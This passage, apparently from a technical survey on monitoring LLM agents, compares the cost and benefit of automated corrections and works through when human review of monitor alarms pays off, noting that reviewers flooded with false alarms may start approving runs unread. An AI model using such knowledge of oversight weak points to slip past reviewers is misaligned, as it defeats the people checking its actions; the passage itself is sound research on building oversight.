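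The number of calls a correction takes, and whether it helps, also depend on the agent. *SecondChance* (2026) counts the calls made in all recovery attempts, including failed ones, and reports 21 calls per complete recovery for GPT-6.1-sol and 415 for Llama-3.3-70B, which usually failed to finish. Wang, Lyu and colleagues found that written guidance from a stronger model raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 points but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2.

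The content of a correction may matter more than its timing. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews a monitoring system whose measurable benefit came from its recovery instructions rather than the timing of its warnings, although a timing effect of up to about 18 points could have gone undetected.

#### Asking a person

A review costs about the same whether the alarm is right or wrong, so its value depends on the share of alarms that are right and the share of failures the reviewer can rescue. Suppose a review costs $3, a success is worth $20 and a reviewer rescues 30% of failing runs. Reviewing a correct alarm brings in $6 on average, so reviews pay for themselves if at least half of alarms are right. The earlier example alarm, which flags 5% of successful runs and 57% of failing ones, is right often enough for an agent that fails on 10% of its runs but not for one that fails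 on 1%.

These figures are for runs that can wait for a reviewer. If the agent pauses before a risky action until the reviewer answers, a false alarm only adds a review and a delay. If the agent continues, the reviewer may be too late to prevent the damage. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may also start approving runs without reading them, so correct alarms would no longer help.
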